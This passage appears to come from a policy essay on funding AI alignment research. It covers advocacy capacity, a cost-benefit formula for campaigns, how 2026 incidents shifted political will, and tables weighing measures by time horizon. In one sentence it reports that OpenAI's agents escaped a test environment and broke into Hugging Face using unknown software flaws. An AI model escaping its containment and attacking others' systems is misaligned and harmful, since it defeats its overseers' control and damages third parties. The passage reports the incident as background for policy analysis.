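There also seems to be room for more advocacy. According to a 2025 estimate, US AI governance has about 56 full-time advocates and 203 researchers. Fewer than 1 percent of the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Many of the people calling for more advocacy are advocates who would benefit if donors agreed, but that doesn't make the figures wrong.

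Persuasion can be slow. In one study, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small change. One meeting with a minister's adviser may achieve as little, so advocates want several independent groups to repeat the message. A funder who rejects the second group as a duplicate may therefore be mistaken.

People inside a company reply that a safety team has to plan with what it has. A team of ten can't negotiate with China, and if it designs its work for Plan A, it may have nothing ready when the company releases its next model. The same applies to a civil servant with one year's budget, who usually can't campaign for a new law either.

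The two positions overlap more than the dispute suggests, because a planner can take current political will as given and still put some resources into raising it for the future. Greenblatt's own advice for Plan E is to increase political will. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* includes "buying time" among the leading company's priorities, partly by demonstrating risks to governments and using AI to develop better ways of verifying agreements.

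A donor could decide how much to spend with a simple test. A campaign is worth its cost if

Δp × B × a > C + H

Here Δp is the increase in the chance that the government adopts a programme, B is the programme's budget, a is the share of that budget that adds useful safety research, C is the campaign's cost, and H is the expected harm from any poor rules the campaign encourages. Suppose a $10 million campaign seeks a $500 million programme, half of which would add useful research. If H is zero, the campaign has to raise the chance of adoption by 4 percentage points.

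H accounts for the risk that early pressure produces bad rules. A government that acts before it understands the technology may regulate the wrong thing, and companies and officials then become attached to the rule. For example, a loosely defined minimum safety compute share could protect other work relabelled as safety research for years. If the campaign has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 million in damage, H is $4 million and the required increase rises to 5.6 points.

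People who think catastrophe is likely and near will accept a larger H, because waiting also has a cost. Those who think superintelligence is far off will prefer to wait for better evidence. Both groups could still agree on early measures that a government can easily reverse, such as a grant round, a testing agreement or a reporting rule that expires after three years.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

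Some people expect political will to rise by itself after a serious accident. The events of 2026 are a limited test of this. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, they used previously unknown software flaws.

Britain's response included the extra £120 million for AISI. In the US, companies signed the voluntary White House accord, but by the end of November Congress hadn't passed the increase for CAISI that the White House had requested before the attack.

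Preparation probably explains part of the difference. AISI already had staff, a multi-year budget and a grant programme, so ministers could add money to it without setting up anything new. Britain's government can also rely on its majority in Parliament. Comparing two countries isn't enough to tell which of these mattered more, and ministers may have planned some of the British increase before the attack.

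The incidents also seem to have raised concern mostly about the kind of harm people had just seen. Most of Britain's wider AI security package went to defence against hackers and disease. Advocates describe a similar reaction to Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability worried officials earlier in the year. They say the officials they met were often interested only in cybersecurity.

Planners of an alignment programme therefore can't count on the next incident to bring funding, but they can have a proposal ready. Astral Codex Ten defends how detailed *AI 2040* is with Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in a crisis, when influence goes to whoever already has a plausible plan. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how the scenario starts with a crude, hurried temporary agreement, which governments later turn into a mature system.

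### Which measures pay off in time

A measure helps only if it produces research before the decisions it should inform. If those decisions are T years away and a measure takes d years to start producing research, it provides T − d useful years, or none if d is larger than T. The table uses the delays estimated in earlier sections. Its last column is based on a 30 percent chance that the decisions are one year away, a 40 percent chance that they are three years away and a 30 percent chance that they are ten years away.

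| Measure | Delay in years | Useful years if T = 1 | If T = 3 | If T = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve time on a public cluster | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| Run a fellowship with an extension | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Make grants from an existing budget | 1.1 | 0 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Build a public cluster | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Start a new US grant programme | 2.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
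| Fund doctorates | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |

The averages compare only speed, and a doctorate that produces a research lead may be worth more than several years of time on a few chips. Someone confident that T is three years still has little reason to pay for doctorates, but someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that T is ten years may want to fund some.

Political support can end before the time available for research does. A new Congress meets every two years, so a US grant programme that takes 2.8 years to produce research needs the support of at least two Congresses. A government that expects to lose power can commit several years of funding to a fellowship or university at the start. This protects the trainees but makes a poor programme harder to stop.

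The next table combines time with political will. Low political will means officials have only their existing powers and budgets. Medium means a national government will spend new money and impose moderate costs on companies. High means governments will accept slower AI development. Each cell adds to the cells on its left and above it.

| Political will | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
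| Low | **Spending:** top up grants to existing teams. **Compute:** reserve public chips and negotiate access to models. **Training:** pay for mentors' time and short conversion courses. | **Spending:** favour safety in existing grant programmes. **Compute:** renew the reserved hours. **Training:** expand fellowships. | **Spending:** give a few groups long grants. **Compute:** add safety to the priorities for planned clusters. **Training:** fund a small number of doctorates. |
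| Medium | **Spending:** enlarge an existing testing institute. **Compute:** rent chips and make companies log their use. **Training:** recruit experienced machine-learning engineers. | **Spending:** start a new grant programme at once. **Compute:** require an audited minimum safety share and build a cluster. **Training:** offer fellows several years of funding. | **Spending:** raise budgets gradually. **Compute:** replace old chips on a schedule. **Training:** expand doctorates in step with future jobs. |
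| High | **Spending:** pass emergency funding. **Compute:** move company chips from capability research to safety. **Training:** second company researchers to safety teams. | **Spending:** pay for rival approaches to the same problem. **Compute:** install equipment to verify an agreement. **Training:** prepare people to check AI-written research. | **Spending:** fund new fields, including the mathematics of alignment. **Compute:** share access between countries. **Training:** build a workforce for a long pause. |

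The measures in the top left cell are worth starting in every case. They work within existing powers, cost little and remain useful if political will rises. Good tests belong in the same group, because people and AI agents can use a test as soon as someone has written it. The doctorates in the top right cell are a small investment in case there is more time.

Most of the measures that require strong political will would be impossible to adopt today, but a government can prepare for them. It could draft the law that would redirect company compute to safety research, agree on how to choose the projects, and arrange security clearances for people who would join. Work on equipment to verify an international agreement also has to begin before anyone signs it.

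Preparation could save a US grant programme about two years by shortening the process from the ordinary 33.5 months to eight. If a bill were already drafted and proposals already reviewed, Congress might provide emergency money in one month and the agency might make awards in another. Recipients would then need six months to hire.

Suppose keeping the plans and reviews current costs $3 million a year for five years, and there is a one-in-five chance of a crisis that leads Congress to fund a $200 million-a-year programme. The $15 million spent on preparation would bring forward $425 million of research if the crisis came, or $85 million on average. The benefit would be much smaller if the recipients had no one to supervise the new staff, so the government would also need to agree in advance which senior researchers would leave their current projects.
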